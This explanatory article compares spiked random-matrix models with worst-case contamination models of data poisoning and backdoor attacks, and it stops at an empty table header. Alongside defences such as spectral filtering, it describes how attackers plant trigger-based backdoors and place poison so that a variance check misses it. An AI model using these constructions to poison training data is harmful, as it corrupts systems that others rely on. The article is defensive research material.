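# Average-case spiked models and worst-case contamination models of data poisoning

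## What is data poisoning, and what are the two ways of modelling it?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system in which an attacker adds examples to the training set or alters existing ones, without the knowledge of whoever trains the model. The simplest attacks aim to make the model less accurate. A backdoor attack preserves the model's ordinary accuracy but makes it misbehave on inputs that contain a trigger chosen by the attacker, which may be as small as one recoloured pixel.

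Researchers use two fields of mathematics to study how much harm a small share of bad examples can do and whether a defender can find them. Random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, gives exact answers when the poison is assumed to have a particular structure. Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, gives bounds that hold whatever the attacker put in. Both are applied to the same attacks, although they rest on very different assumptions about the attacker.

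An attack can succeed with a very small share of bad examples. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In one attack, they added a grey pixel to pictures of planes and labelled the pictures as birds. With 250 such images, 5% of the target label, the trained network still scored 92–93% on ordinary test images, about the same as a clean network, but it labelled about 90% of test images with the grey pixel as birds. For models that process source code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks that succeed every time with 1% of the data poisoned.

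### What a defender can inspect

Accuracy on clean test data does not reveal a backdoor, so the defender has to examine the training data. Tran and colleagues found that the signal in raw pixels was too weak, because ordinary images already differ so much from one another. They had more success with feature vectors, the lists of numbers that a trained network computes from each input at its later layers, before it outputs a label. The trigger by itself predicts the attacker's label, so training tends to amplify the part of the features that responds to it. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) likewise explains that the poisoned samples share a feature, which creates a dominant direction in the covariance.

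Take n feature vectors x₁, …, xₙ from examples with the same label, each of them d numbers long, with average x̄. Their sample covariance is the d × d matrix

S = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ.

For any unit vector u, uᵀSu is the variance of the data along u. The top eigenvector of S is the direction of largest variance, and the top eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. A group of poisoned samples that sits apart from the clean ones increases the variance along the line between the two groups. If the increase is large enough, the top eigenvector lies close to that line, and the samples furthest out along the eigenvector are suspect.

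Tran and colleagues turned this into a defence. For each label, they scored every sample by its squared distance from the average along the top eigenvector, removed the highest-scoring samples (1.5 times the assumed number of poisons) and retrained the network. The misclassification rate on marked images fell to within 1% of the rate for a network trained only on clean data. Cruder scores worked less well, because the lengths of the feature vectors and their projections onto a random direction both overlapped heavily between clean and poisoned images.

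A numerical example based on this experiment makes the two theories easier to compare. Suppose a class contains n = 5,000 samples with d = 512 features each, a plausible width for a network layer, and the attacker controls a fraction ε = 0.05 of the samples, or 250. The ratio of dimension to sample size, γ = d/n, is then 0.102, and its square root is 0.32.

### The spiked model

Suppose the clean feature vectors are independent draws from N(0, I), a Gaussian distribution centred at zero with variance 1 in every direction. The poisoned ones come from N(Δ, I), the same distribution shifted by a fixed vector Δ, called the displacement. Each sample is poisoned with probability ε.

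The covariance of the mixture follows in one step. Along a direction u, each group has variance 1 around its own centre. The centre itself is 0 with probability 1−ε and u·Δ with probability ε, which adds a variance of ε(1−ε)(u·Δ)². The covariance is therefore

I + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The covariance matrix has one eigenvalue equal to 1 + s, where s = ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² is the spike strength, and in the running example the other 511 all equal 1. An attacker can produce the same spike with fewer poisoned samples by placing them farther away. For small ε, halving their number and moving them about 1.4 times as far away leaves s nearly unchanged.

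Statisticians call a covariance of this kind spiked. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, credit the model to Iain Johnstone, who proposed it to explain why a few sample eigenvalues are often well separated from the rest in real data. The form also appears in work on backdoors that does not start from random matrices. In a proof in *Poison as a Cure* (2019), the second moments of poisoned data equal a multiple of the identity plus ε times a rank-one matrix. The factor 1−ε is absent because the calculation does not subtract the mean.

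The defender sees only the sample covariance S, which differs a good deal from this covariance when d is a sizeable fraction of n. Even without poison, the eigenvalues of S spread over an interval from (1−√γ)² to (1+√γ)², known as the bulk, instead of gathering near 1. In the running example, the bulk runs from 0.46 to 1.74. A direction with sample variance 1.7 is therefore not evidence of poisoning, and a poison spike has to stand out against this spread.

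Exact results are available in the proportional regime, the limit in which d and n grow together while γ stays fixed. If s is at most √γ, the top sample eigenvalue converges to the bulk edge (1+√γ)², exactly as it does for clean data. If s is greater than √γ, it converges to

(1 + s)(1 + γ/s),

which lies outside the bulk. Sakuma and Valeau (2026), in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, give a recent statement of both cases. The top eigenvector changes its behaviour at the same point. Its squared overlap with the poison, meaning the squared cosine of the angle between the eigenvector and Δ, converges to

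(1 − γ/s²)/(1 + γ/s)

above the threshold and to zero below it, a result that Donoho and Ghorbani (2018), in *Optimal Covariance Estimation for Condition Number Loss in the Spiked Model*, set out along with its history.

If s = 1 in the running example, the poison doubles the true variance along its direction from 1 to 2. The top sample eigenvalue should then be about 2.20, somewhat above the true value of 2, and the squared overlap should be about 0.81.

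The value s = √γ is the BBP threshold, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who discovered the transition for complex Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. Baik and Silverstein extended the eigenvalue limits to real data and to many non-Gaussian distributions, and checked the limits at finite size. With 2,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions and a true top eigenvalue of 4, the formula predicts a top sample eigenvalue of 4.67. One Gaussian dataset gave 4.59, and one dataset with entries of ±1 gave 4.67. With a tenth as many samples and dimensions, the values were 4.66 and 4.71. These are single simulated datasets, but they suggest that the limits are fairly accurate at the scale of the running example.

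The threshold is an effect of high dimension. Sakuma and Valeau point out that when d/n tends to zero, every spike becomes visible and there is no transition. If a defender could keep collecting clean and poisoned samples at the same ε and with the same number of features, they would eventually see any fixed displacement in the top eigenvalue.

*BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (Dumitriu, Flynn and Wang, 2026) distinguishes detecting whether there is a spike from recovering a direction that correlates with it. The eigenvalue can help a defender decide whether to raise an alarm, and the eigenvector can help decide which samples to remove. In the spiked model, both start to work at the same threshold.

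The theorem of Baik and Silverstein covers samples made by applying a fixed matrix to vectors of independent entries. A mixture of two clusters does not have that form, although its covariance has the right form. The whole data matrix can instead be written as Gaussian noise plus the rank-one term Δbᵀ, where b is a list of zeros and ones that marks the poisoned samples. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, analyse random rectangular matrices with such terms added, and for Gaussian noise their analysis leads to the same three formulas. Miolane (2019), in *Phase transitions in spiked matrix estimation*, lists the clustering of Gaussian mixtures as a special case of a generalised spiked model.

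The same idea can describe the model trained on the poisoned data, as well as the data itself. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) start from Gaussian inputs, add a fixed trigger vector to a fraction of them, flip the labels of those inputs and fit a regularised linear regression. They then derive the limiting distribution of the regression's output on a new input that carries the trigger. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) credits them with a first high-dimensional step of this kind, and extends the analysis to general convex losses and inputs with correlated features.

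### Contamination models

Robust statistics makes an assumption about the clean data but none about the poison except its quantity. The subject goes back to work by John Tukey and Peter Huber in the 1960s. Huber's 1964 model is still the standard starting point, and *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines it alongside two stronger models.

In Huber contamination, samples are drawn independently from (1−ε)D + εQ, where D is the clean distribution and Q is any distribution the attacker chooses. The attacker may know D and the defender's algorithm when choosing Q. Each sample is poisoned with probability ε, so the number of poisoned samples varies. In the running example, it is 250 on average, give or take about 15.

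An oblivious adversary has the same knowledge but chooses individual points, picking εn positions in the dataset and their values before the clean samples are drawn. The poisoned points can therefore depend on one another, but not on the values the clean samples turn out to take. For instance, the adversary could choose 250 points that average exactly to a target vector, which independent draws from a spread-out distribution would not do.

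An adaptive adversary sees the clean samples, then replaces up to εn of them with anything. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, call this the strong contamination model. The adversary can tailor the new points to the clean ones and choose which clean points to remove. Deleting the 250 samples furthest out in some direction shifts the average even if none of the new points is unusual. An oblivious adversary, by contrast, can only remove clean samples at random.

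The spiked model is at the bottom of this scale. It is Huber contamination with D = N(0, I) and Q restricted to Gaussians of the form N(Δ, I).

| Model, from least freedom to most | What the attacker chooses | What the choice can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Spiked model | The vector Δ | The clean distribution and the algorithm |
| Huber contamination | Any distribution for the poison | The clean distribution and the algorithm |
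| Oblivious adversary | Every poisoned point, with any dependence among them | The clean distribution and the algorithm |
| Adaptive adversary | Every poisoned point, and which clean samples to delete | All of the above, and the clean samples themselves |

A defence that provably withstands an adaptive adversary also withstands every attacker above that adversary in the table, provided that the clean data satisfy the same assumption. If an attack succeeds by only shifting a Gaussian cloud, every attacker further down the table can use it too. How much the extra freedom helps the attacker depends on what the defender is trying to compute.

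For decades, the good estimators known for these models could not be computed efficiently. Diakonikolas and Kane give the example of Tukey's median, which estimates the centre of a Gaussian accurately under contamination but is NP-hard to compute in general, so a fast exact method probably doesn't exist. The efficient estimators known at the time could tolerate only a negligible fraction of outliers in high dimensions. In 2016, Ilias Diakonikolas and five co-authors, and separately Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala, published the first efficient algorithms for robustly estimating means and covariances in high dimensions. Tran and colleagues took the idea for their backdoor detector from this line of work.

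### For one poison, or for every poison

The theorems in the two traditions differ in form as well as in their assumptions. A spiked theorem fixes Δ before the samples are drawn and gives the exact number to which the top eigenvalue converges in probability. Such theorems can describe failure as precisely as success. For example, below the threshold, the top eigenvector has no useful correlation with the poison.

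A contamination result is an inequality, usually for finite n, about a particular algorithm: its output is within a stated distance of the truth for every corruption within the budget. The probability in such a theorem comes from the clean samples, along with any random choices in the algorithm or in the attack, and its position matters. Let τ be a small allowance for failure. Against a Huber or oblivious attacker, the claim is

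for every corruption, P(error ≤ bound) ≥ 1 − τ,

and against an adaptive attacker it is

P(for every corruption, error ≤ bound) ≥ 1 − τ.

Under the weaker statement, each attack may succeed on its own small set of draws. An attacker who sees the draw could pick an attack that succeeds on it, so the stronger statement has to rule out all attacks at once.

In the running example, the attacker in the spiked model chooses 512 numbers, the entries of Δ, before the data exist. An adaptive adversary reads the data first, then chooses which 250 samples to overwrite and all 250 × 512 = 128,000 numbers in them. It can insert 250 copies of one point, or spread the poison over a hundred directions so that none stands out. The three formulas for a shifted Gaussian cloud don't cover such cases, but a worst-case bound does. However, the bound is equally large for a clumsy attack that does no harm, so it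 doesn't predict well what any particular attack will do.

Both kinds of theorem need assumptions about the clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane show why with a family of distributions on the real line in which exactly one point has positive probability, equal to ε, and that point is the mean. Without corruption, the mean is easy to find because it is the only value that appears more than once. But an adversary who can corrupt an ε fraction of the samples can replace every copy of that value with arbitrary points, which removes all information about the mean.

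## What does robust statistics prove when the poison is arbitrary?

The worst-case theory is most complete for the modest task of estimating the mean of the clean data when an attacker controls a fraction ε of the samples. In one dimension, the median does this well. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) shows that poison added to a large Gaussian sample moves the median by at most about √(π/2)·ε, or 1.25ε, standard deviations. For ε = 0.05, that is about 0.06 standard deviations, however far out the attacker puts the poison.

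### Why simple estimators fail in high dimension

A single poisoned sample, placed far enough away, can move an ordinary average by any amount. Discarding the samples that are implausibly far from the centre and averaging the rest is not an adequate defence when there are many features. The squared length of a draw from N(0, I) is a sum of d squares that each average 1, so the length is close to √d. In the running example, clean samples lie about 22.6 from their mean, give or take 0.7, and a cut-off must be larger than that to keep them. An attacker can therefore put all 250 poisoned samples at distance 22.6 in a single direction, which shifts the average by ε√d = 1.13 without any of them being discarded. By comparison, the average of 5,000 clean samples is typically only about √(d/n) = 0.32 from the true mean.

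Taking the median of each coordinate separately is no better. Suppose the 250 poisoned samples are all copies of the vector (1, 1, …, 1), whose length is also 22.6. They raise the median by about 0.066 in each of the 512 coordinates, so the total error is 0.066 × 22.6 = 1.49, which is larger than the error of the plain average on the same data. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the samples, can also be off by order ε√d when the outliers all lie on one side.

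An estimator that checks every direction avoids the factor √d. If the defender projects the data onto a unit vector u and takes the median, the true mean must lie in a slab that extends about 1.25ε to either side of that median. Intersecting the slabs for a fine grid of directions leaves a small convex region, and a suitable centre of this region serves as the estimate. Diakonikolas and colleagues bound its error by about √π·ε, or 1.77ε, in any dimension. However, the number of directions in the grid grows exponentially with d, so the method is impractical for 512 features.

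No method can do much better, even with unlimited data. Two Gaussians with identity covariance and means about 2.5ε apart overlap so much that an attacker can add poison to either one and produce exactly the same mixture. A defender can't tell from the mixture which Gaussian the clean data came from, so any estimate is at least about 1.25ε from one of the two means. More data shrinks the sampling error √(d/n) towards zero but doesn't reduce this error.

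### Only outliers that pull together matter

Many outliers do little harm to the mean. If the attacker places the 250 samples at distance 22.6 in random directions, their effects on the mean largely cancel, and it shifts by only about 0.07. The defender may be unable to tell such samples from clean ones, as Diakonikolas and Kane note, but only has to deal with outliers that shift the mean in roughly the same direction.

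Such a group increases the variance in one direction, as the spike does in the spiked model. To move the average by m, a fraction ε of the samples must lie about m/ε away on average, which adds about m²/ε to the variance in that direction. With ε = 0.05 and m = 1.13, the increase is about 25, compared with a clean variance of 1.

This makes the search much easier. Finding a direction in which the median is badly off may require trying exponentially many directions, but a computer can find the top eigenvector of the sample covariance quickly, even with thousands of features.

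### Stability of the clean data

An attacker who can delete clean samples may also reduce the variance, which could hide the trace. The theory therefore needs a condition on how the clean data behave after deletions. Diakonikolas and Kane call it stability. Fix ε and a number δ that is at least ε. A set of clean samples from a distribution with mean μ is (ε, δ)-stable if, for every unit vector u and every subset that keeps at least a 1−ε share of the set,

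- the average of u·(x − μ) over the subset lies between −δ and δ, and
- the average of (u·(x − μ))² over the subset is within δ²/ε of 1.

If up to a fraction ε of the clean samples are deleted, the mean of the rest is still within δ of the true mean, and their variance is within δ²/ε of the true variance, in any direction. The number δ is called the stability error.

Deleting the samples furthest out on one side shifts the mean of Gaussian data the most. Removing the top 5% of a standard Gaussian shifts its mean by 0.11. Removing the 5% furthest from the centre, on both sides, reduces its variance from 1 to 0.76. When ε is small, the extreme samples lie roughly √(2 log(1/ε)) standard deviations out, so deleting them shifts the mean by order ε√log(1/ε). With order d/ε² samples, a Gaussian dataset is stable with δ of this order, with high probability. The same is true of any identity-covariance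 distribution that is subgaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's in any direction. If the defender assumes only that the clean variance is at most 1 in every direction, order d/ε samples (up to logarithmic factors) give a stability error of order √ε.

Stability is a property of the clean samples alone. If they are stable, the certificate below holds deterministically for every corruption simultaneously, as any guarantee against an adaptive adversary must.

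### The spectral certificate

Suppose the clean set was stable, and the attacker has replaced a fraction ε of it with anything. If the largest eigenvalue of the resulting sample covariance S is at most 1 + λ, then the average x̄ satisfies

‖x̄ − μ‖ ≤ constant × (δ + √(ελ)).

The proof is short. Split the data into the surviving clean samples, with covariance S_C, and the poisoned ones, with covariance S_B. Let Δ be the displacement between the two averages. For any data at all,

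S = (1−ε)S_C + εS_B + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term is the spike of the spiked model, but here the two groups can have any shape. Now take u along Δ and measure the variance in that direction. The left side is at most 1 + λ. The surviving clean samples contribute at least (1−ε)(1 − δ²/ε), up to a constant factor on δ²/ε, because they are stable. The poison's own variance is unknown, but it can't be negative, so the proof simply drops it. What remains is

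ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ λ + constant × δ²/ε,

and hence ‖Δ‖ is at most a constant times √(λ/ε) + δ/ε. The average of all the data is the average of the surviving clean samples plus εΔ. The clean part is within δ of μ, and ε‖Δ‖ is at most a constant times √(ελ) + δ. Adding the two gives the result.

The defender can therefore compute the largest eigenvalue and, if it is small, trust the average without knowing what the attacker did.

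The term δ reflects an error that an attacker can actually cause, not an artefact of the proof. Suppose the attacker deletes the 5% of clean samples furthest from the centre along some direction and puts the poison 2.4 standard deviations out on one side. The deletions lower the variance and the poison raises it back to exactly 1. The average has moved by 0.12, but the variance in that direction is unchanged, so checking it would not reveal the shift.

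The certificate works in only one direction, because a large eigenvalue doesn't show that the average is wrong. If half the poison is far out on one side and half is equally far out on the other, the variance is huge but the average is unaffected. So the defender also needs a procedure for data that fail the test.

### The filter

The usual procedure is a filter, which removes suspicious samples until the remaining data pass a test. Diakonikolas and Kane show that a filter works under stability alone when each round runs as follows.

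1. Compute the average x̄, the sample covariance and its top eigenvector v.
2. If the top eigenvalue is below a threshold 1 + λ, with λ a suitable multiple of δ²/ε, stop and return x̄.
3. Otherwise, give each sample the score (v·(x − x̄))², as Tran and colleagues did. Keep the scores of the highest-scoring fraction ε and set all the others to zero.
4. Remove each sample with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, then start again with the samples that are left.

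With this threshold, √(ελ) is of order δ, so the final error is also of order δ.

In the attack with 250 copies of (1, 1, …, 1), the top eigenvector lies almost exactly along the poison. The poison has moved the average by 1.13, so each copy is still 21.5 away from it and scores about 460, while clean samples score 2.3 on average. The 250 copies have the highest scores, and because those scores are equal, the filter removes all the copies in one round.

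The filter sometimes removes clean samples too, but on average it removes at least as many poisoned ones. Before any scores are set to zero, the scores of all n samples add up to n times the variance along v, which exceeds n(1 + λ). Stability limits the clean samples' total to about n(1 + δ²/ε), plus a small correction for the error in x̄. When λ is at least 8δ²/ε, the poisoned samples must therefore account for at least two-thirds of nλ, or about 5.3nδ²/ε. There are at most εn poisoned samples, so the εn largest scores add up to at least that much.

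The clean samples among those top scores make up at most a fraction ε of the clean set, and stability limits how much variance such a fraction can add. Their scores sum to at most about 2nδ²/ε, less than half the total. Since the filter removes samples in proportion to their scores, it removes at least as many poisoned samples as clean ones in expectation. Moving the poison doesn't help the attacker, because if it adds a lot of variance in some direction, it accounts for most of the score there, and if it doesn't, the certificate applies.

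A guarantee that holds on average in each round doesn't rule out a run of unlucky rounds, so the proof tracks the number of missing clean samples plus the number of remaining poisoned ones. This total starts at 2εn, or 500 in the running example, because the attacker has deleted 250 clean samples and inserted 250 others. It never rises in expectation and can't go below zero, so it is a non-negative supermartingale, and the probability that it ever triples is at most 1/3. Therefore, with probability at least 2/3, at least a fraction 1−6ε of the clean set survives throughout, which is enough for the certificate to apply when the filter stops.

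If the filter decides on each sample independently, a finer analysis reduces the failure probability from one-third to a value exponentially small in εn. Another version reduces the weights of samples instead of deleting them. The tracked quantity then can't rise, but the method tends to need more rounds. *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* (Prasad, Balakrishnan and Ravikumar, 2019) removes one sample per round, drawn with probability proportional to its score. If τ is the allowed failure probability, the filter stops after a number of rounds of order εn + log(1/τ), and its error is of order √(ε + log(1/τ)/n) times the largest clean standard deviation. It needs an upper bound on the clean covariance as input.

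### An accurate mean is not a list of poisoned samples

These theorems bound the error of an estimate, but they do not guarantee that the defender finds the poisoned samples. The proofs allow a filter to keep many poisoned samples and remove many clean ones. In the running example, 6εn is 1,500, so the filter may remove up to 1,500 clean samples to neutralise 250 poisoned ones. The constants are loose, and a real filter would usually do much better, but no theorem here guarantees that.

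The filter can also leave all the poison in place. If the 250 samples sit one standard deviation from the clean mean, they shift the average by 0.05. That is less than the error of 1.25ε that no estimator can rule out, so the filter may immediately return the whole dataset and still meet its guarantee. If an attacker draws the poison from the clean distribution itself, there is nothing to detect and the mean is not harmed.

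This limitation is serious for backdoors, because samples that barely change the average feature vector may still teach a network to respond to a trigger. To draw conclusions about the trained network, a defender has to apply robust estimation to a quantity that governs training, such as the average gradient.

### Error rates and sample sizes

The error a defender can guarantee depends on what the defender knows about the clean data and whether the attacker can delete clean samples. The table omits constant factors, and its sample sizes also omit logarithmic factors. Distances are in units of the clean data's standard deviation.

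| Clean data | Attacker | Error of efficient algorithms | Samples | Is the error of the best possible order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, identity covariance | Adaptive | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² | No, slower algorithms reach ε |
| Gaussian, identity covariance | Huber | ε | d/ε² | Yes |
| Subgaussian, identity covariance | Adaptive | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² | Yes |
| Identity covariance, bounded k-th moments | Adaptive | ε^(1−1/k) | d/ε^(2−2/k) | Yes |
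| Variance at most 1 in every direction | Adaptive | √ε | d/ε | Yes |

The Huber row comes from *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023), and the other rows come from Diakonikolas and Kane's survey.

The rates get worse as the assumptions get weaker because genuine extreme values become harder to distinguish from poison. Suppose a feature equals 1/√ε in a fraction ε of the samples and zero in the rest. If the nonzero samples are genuine, the feature has mean √ε and variance of about 1. If they are poison, the clean feature is always zero, so its mean is zero. The data are the same in both cases, so any estimate of the mean is off by at least √ε/2 in one of them.

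For ε = 0.05, the three main rates are 0.05, 0.09 and 0.22. A defender of a neural network can rarely count on the two smaller ones, because the features aren't exactly Gaussian and their covariance is unknown. Even for Gaussian data, the 2017 method that reaches order ε in polynomial time requires a known covariance. Its version for an unknown covariance takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. An upper limit on the variance is a more realistic assumption, and it gives the √ε rate, which is 0.22 here.

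The sample sizes are also demanding. With d = 512 and ε = 0.05, d/ε² is about 205,000 and d/ε about 10,000, while the running example has 5,000 samples. A smaller sample isn't useless. These are the sizes at which the chance error √(d/n) falls to about ε or √ε, and below them chance does more damage than poison. Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024), in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, state a bound that keeps the two sources of error apart. When the clean variance is at most 1 in every direction and n is at least of order d log d, the error is at most a constant times

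√(ε/(1−2ε)) + √(d/n).

In the running example, the poison term is 0.24 and the chance term is 0.32. Their sum is not a usable numerical guarantee because the constant is unspecified, but the poison term no longer grows with the dimension.

### Why efficient algorithms stop short for Gaussian data

The factor √log(1/ε) comes from checking samples along one direction at a time. Some clean Gaussian samples lie about √log(1/ε) standard deviations from the mean along any given direction, so a filter can't confidently remove poison placed there. If all the poison sits at that distance on one side, it moves the average by about ε√log(1/ε) standard deviations.

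Diakonikolas and colleagues got around this in 2017 by looking in about log(1/ε) perpendicular directions at once. A clean sample may be far out along one of them but is very unlikely to be far out along many. Their filter controls the poison's influence everywhere except in a subspace of about log(1/ε) dimensions, which is small enough for the grid of slabs described earlier. This was the first efficient algorithm with error of order ε, and its error is within a factor √2 of the best possible. The attacker in their theorem may inspect the clean samples before adding poison but can't delete any. This suggests that deletion, more than knowledge of the data, makes the Gaussian problem harder for efficient algorithms.

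Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, had already given strong evidence that no efficient algorithm reaches error of order ε against an attacker who can also delete samples. Their result concerns statistical-query algorithms, which submit bounded functions and receive each function's average over the data distribution, up to a stated precision, instead of looking at individual samples. Spectral methods, moment methods and most local search procedures can work this way, including the filter.

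The proof hides the attack in one direction:

1. Choose a secret unit vector v. In every direction perpendicular to v, the data are standard Gaussian.
2. Along v, start from a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean ε. This is the clean distribution.
3. Alter it slightly near its centre by adding a polynomial to its density, which removes probability in some places and adds it in others. Choose the polynomial so that the first m moments (the mean, the variance and so on) equal those of a Gaussian with mean zero.

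Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart show that the alteration can be as small as ε/100 while m grows like the fourth root of log(1/ε). In that case, the attacker hides a shift 100 times as large as the fraction of the data it corrupts. This attack is a more elaborate form of the trick in which deletions and additions together kept the variance at 1.

Any test based on the average, the covariance or another moment up to order m gives the same answer as for clean data centred at zero. A test based on moments of order m + 1 has to consider about d^(m+1) of them. Guessing v is also impractical, because a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and the data look almost perfectly Gaussian along a random one. A statistical-query algorithm therefore needs either exponentially many queries or answers so precise that estimating them from samples takes more than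 polynomial time. The full theorem covers every error rate that improves on ε√log(1/ε) by a fixed power of log(1/ε). A slower algorithm in the same paper filters on higher moments and reaches error of order ε in time of about d to the power √log(1/ε), so the barrier is computational rather than information-theoretic.

The bound rules out only one broad class of algorithms, although the 2023 paper on Huber contamination cites similar evidence for a related class, the low-degree polynomial tests. It also doesn't apply to Huber contamination, where the attacker can't delete anything and efficient algorithms can reach order ε. The practical effect is small, since the factor √log(1/ε) is 1.7 when ε is 5% and 2.6 when it is 0.1%. The theorem matters mainly because it distinguishes two kinds of attacker who can do about equal damage when the defender has unlimited computing time.

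### Improvements in 2023 and 2024

The early algorithms were efficient only in the sense that they ran in polynomial time. The 2017 theorem for error of order ε requires a number of samples that grows like d⁶/ε², which for 512 features is more than any dataset contains. The 2023 algorithm for Huber contamination reduces this to d/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and runs in time almost proportional to the size of the data. It filters along several random directions, chosen to favour high variance. When a few eigenvectors dominate, these directions nearly coincide, so the algorithm cleans the remaining directions and handles the small subspace spanned by the dominant eigenvectors separately.

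Memory was another obstacle, since earlier methods stored the whole dataset and needed space of at least order d². *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives a filter that reads each sample once and uses memory roughly proportional to d. A standard filter may need about d rounds, and storing the rule for each round would again take d² numbers. The streaming filter reduces the number of rounds to a polynomial in log(d/ε). Its errors are the familiar √ε and ε√log(1/ε), but it needs more data, of order d²/ε² in the subgaussian case, which is about 100 million samples for the running example.

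Chen and colleagues studied very large poison fractions. At ε = 1/2 the problem becomes impossible, because the attacker can supply a second dataset as large and as plausible as the clean one. Most filters have guarantees only for ε below some small constant. Two earlier variants tolerate any fraction below one-half, but their error bounds grow faster than the optimal rate as ε approaches it. Chen and colleagues achieve the optimal rate over the whole range. At ε = 0.45, with a clean variance of at most 1 and ignoring constants, their bound is 2.1, compared with 6.7 and 21 for the earlier variants. Their method replaces the filter with sum-of-squares optimisation, which searches for a plausible clean dataset by solving a system of polynomial constraints. It runs in polynomial time when the defender assumes only bounded variance. For Gaussian data near one-half, the error is of order √log(1/(1−2ε)),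 which is also optimal, but the time and the number of samples grow quasi-polynomially as 1−2ε approaches zero.

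## How do the two models judge the same dataset?

Suppose poison has shifted the average feature vector in the running example. Both theories give formulas for how large the shift must be before a defender can notice it or correct for it, and the results depend heavily on the number of samples. Here, the poison fraction stays at 5% and the dimension at 512, while the sample size grows from 5,000 to 500,000. The defender knows that the clean covariance is the identity but doesn't know the clean mean. The figures for this example come from putting these values into the formulas, not from a published experiment.

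### 5,000 samples

A Gaussian cloud of poison shows up in the top eigenvalue once its spike strength, ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖², exceeds √γ. With 5,000 samples and ε = 0.05, √γ is 0.32, so ‖Δ‖² must exceed 0.32/0.0475 = 6.7, a displacement ‖Δ‖ of about 2.6. Poison at that distance moves the average by ε‖Δ‖ = 0.13.

This shift is less than half the chance error √(d/n) = 0.32 that the average would have without poison. It can still be detectable from the eigenvalue because the chance error is spread over 512 directions, with about 0.014 in each, while the poison shifts the average in only one. The two errors are nearly perpendicular, so the typical total error rises only from 0.32 to 0.35, and a defender who just wants an accurate mean has little reason to worry.

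At this sample size, 250 poisoned samples do not worsen the best worst-case error rate for estimating the mean. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) proves that the best possible squared error for a Gaussian mean is of the order of d/n or ε², whichever is larger. The term d/n dominates as long as the number of poisoned samples is at most of order √(nd), which is 1,600 here. Tukey's median achieves the best rate, but the coordinate-by-coordinate median's rate gets worse beyond about √n = 71 outliers.

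With fewer than about d/ε² = 204,800 samples, a bound on the total error mostly reflects random sampling error. The defender can use the spiked model, but not this bound, to determine whether the data contain a cluster of poison.

"Visible" here means visible in the top eigenvalue. Miolane points out that computing the top eigenvector makes no use of what the defender already knows about the signal. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition in Correlated Spiked Models* (Li, 2025) reviews what other methods can do below the threshold. If the entries of the hidden direction are random signs or independent Gaussians, no test can reliably detect the spike there, however long it runs. If only a small enough share of the entries are nonzero, searching through all sparse directions can find some spikes below the threshold, but it takes exponential time. These results assume that the signal varies from sample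 to sample like a Gaussian variable. Poison is either present in a sample or absent from it, which makes the data slightly skewed, and other tests can use that skew.

### 500,000 samples

With 100 times as many samples, √γ falls to 0.032. The spike is now visible from a displacement of about 0.82, which moves the average by only 0.041. The clean and poisoned clouds overlap almost completely, so no defender could confidently tell which individual samples are poisoned. The poisoning still changes the top eigenvalue because it shifts 25,000 samples in the same direction.

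The chance error is now 0.032, small enough for worst-case bounds to be informative about poison. These bounds are limited by the median's worst-case shift, which is roughly 1.25ε. Loh (2023) gives the exact value in *Robust statistics*. When all the poison lies on one side, the median shifts to the b for which (1−ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, where Φ(b) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below b. For ε = 0.05, b is 0.066.

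Martin and Zamar (1993), in *Efficiency-Constrained Bias-Robust Estimation of Location*, credit Huber's 1964 paper with proving that the median has the smallest worst-case bias of any estimate that shifts by the same amount as the data. They add that the median uses clean data inefficiently. Its efficiency is 2/π, so it needs about 57% more clean Gaussian samples than the average does to be equally precise.

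The same limit applies in 512 dimensions, because an estimate of the whole mean also gives an estimate along each direction. A defender who makes no assumption about the poison therefore can't guarantee an error below 0.066, even with unlimited data and computing time. A defender who trusts the spiked model and finds nothing in the top eigenvalue can conclude that the shift is at most about 0.041.

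### The crossover at d/ε²

The sample size at which this happens follows from the threshold formula. Setting ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² equal to √(d/n) and multiplying the resulting displacement by ε gives the smallest visible shift,

√(ε/(1−ε)) × (d/n)^(1/4) ≈ √ε (d/n)^(1/4).

This is less than ε when (d/n)^(1/4) is less than √ε, or in other words when n is greater than d/ε².

The smallest visible shift is the geometric mean of ε, the poison's worst-case effect, and √(d/n), the chance error, so it always lies between them. With few samples, the chance error is larger, and the eigenvalue detects poison that is too weak to matter much for the mean. With many samples, the worst-case effect is larger, and the eigenvalue detects shifts that no worst-case method can guarantee to correct. All three quantities are about equal at n = d/ε².

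| Samples | Poisoned samples | Chance error √(d/n) | Smallest visible displacement | Smallest visible shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
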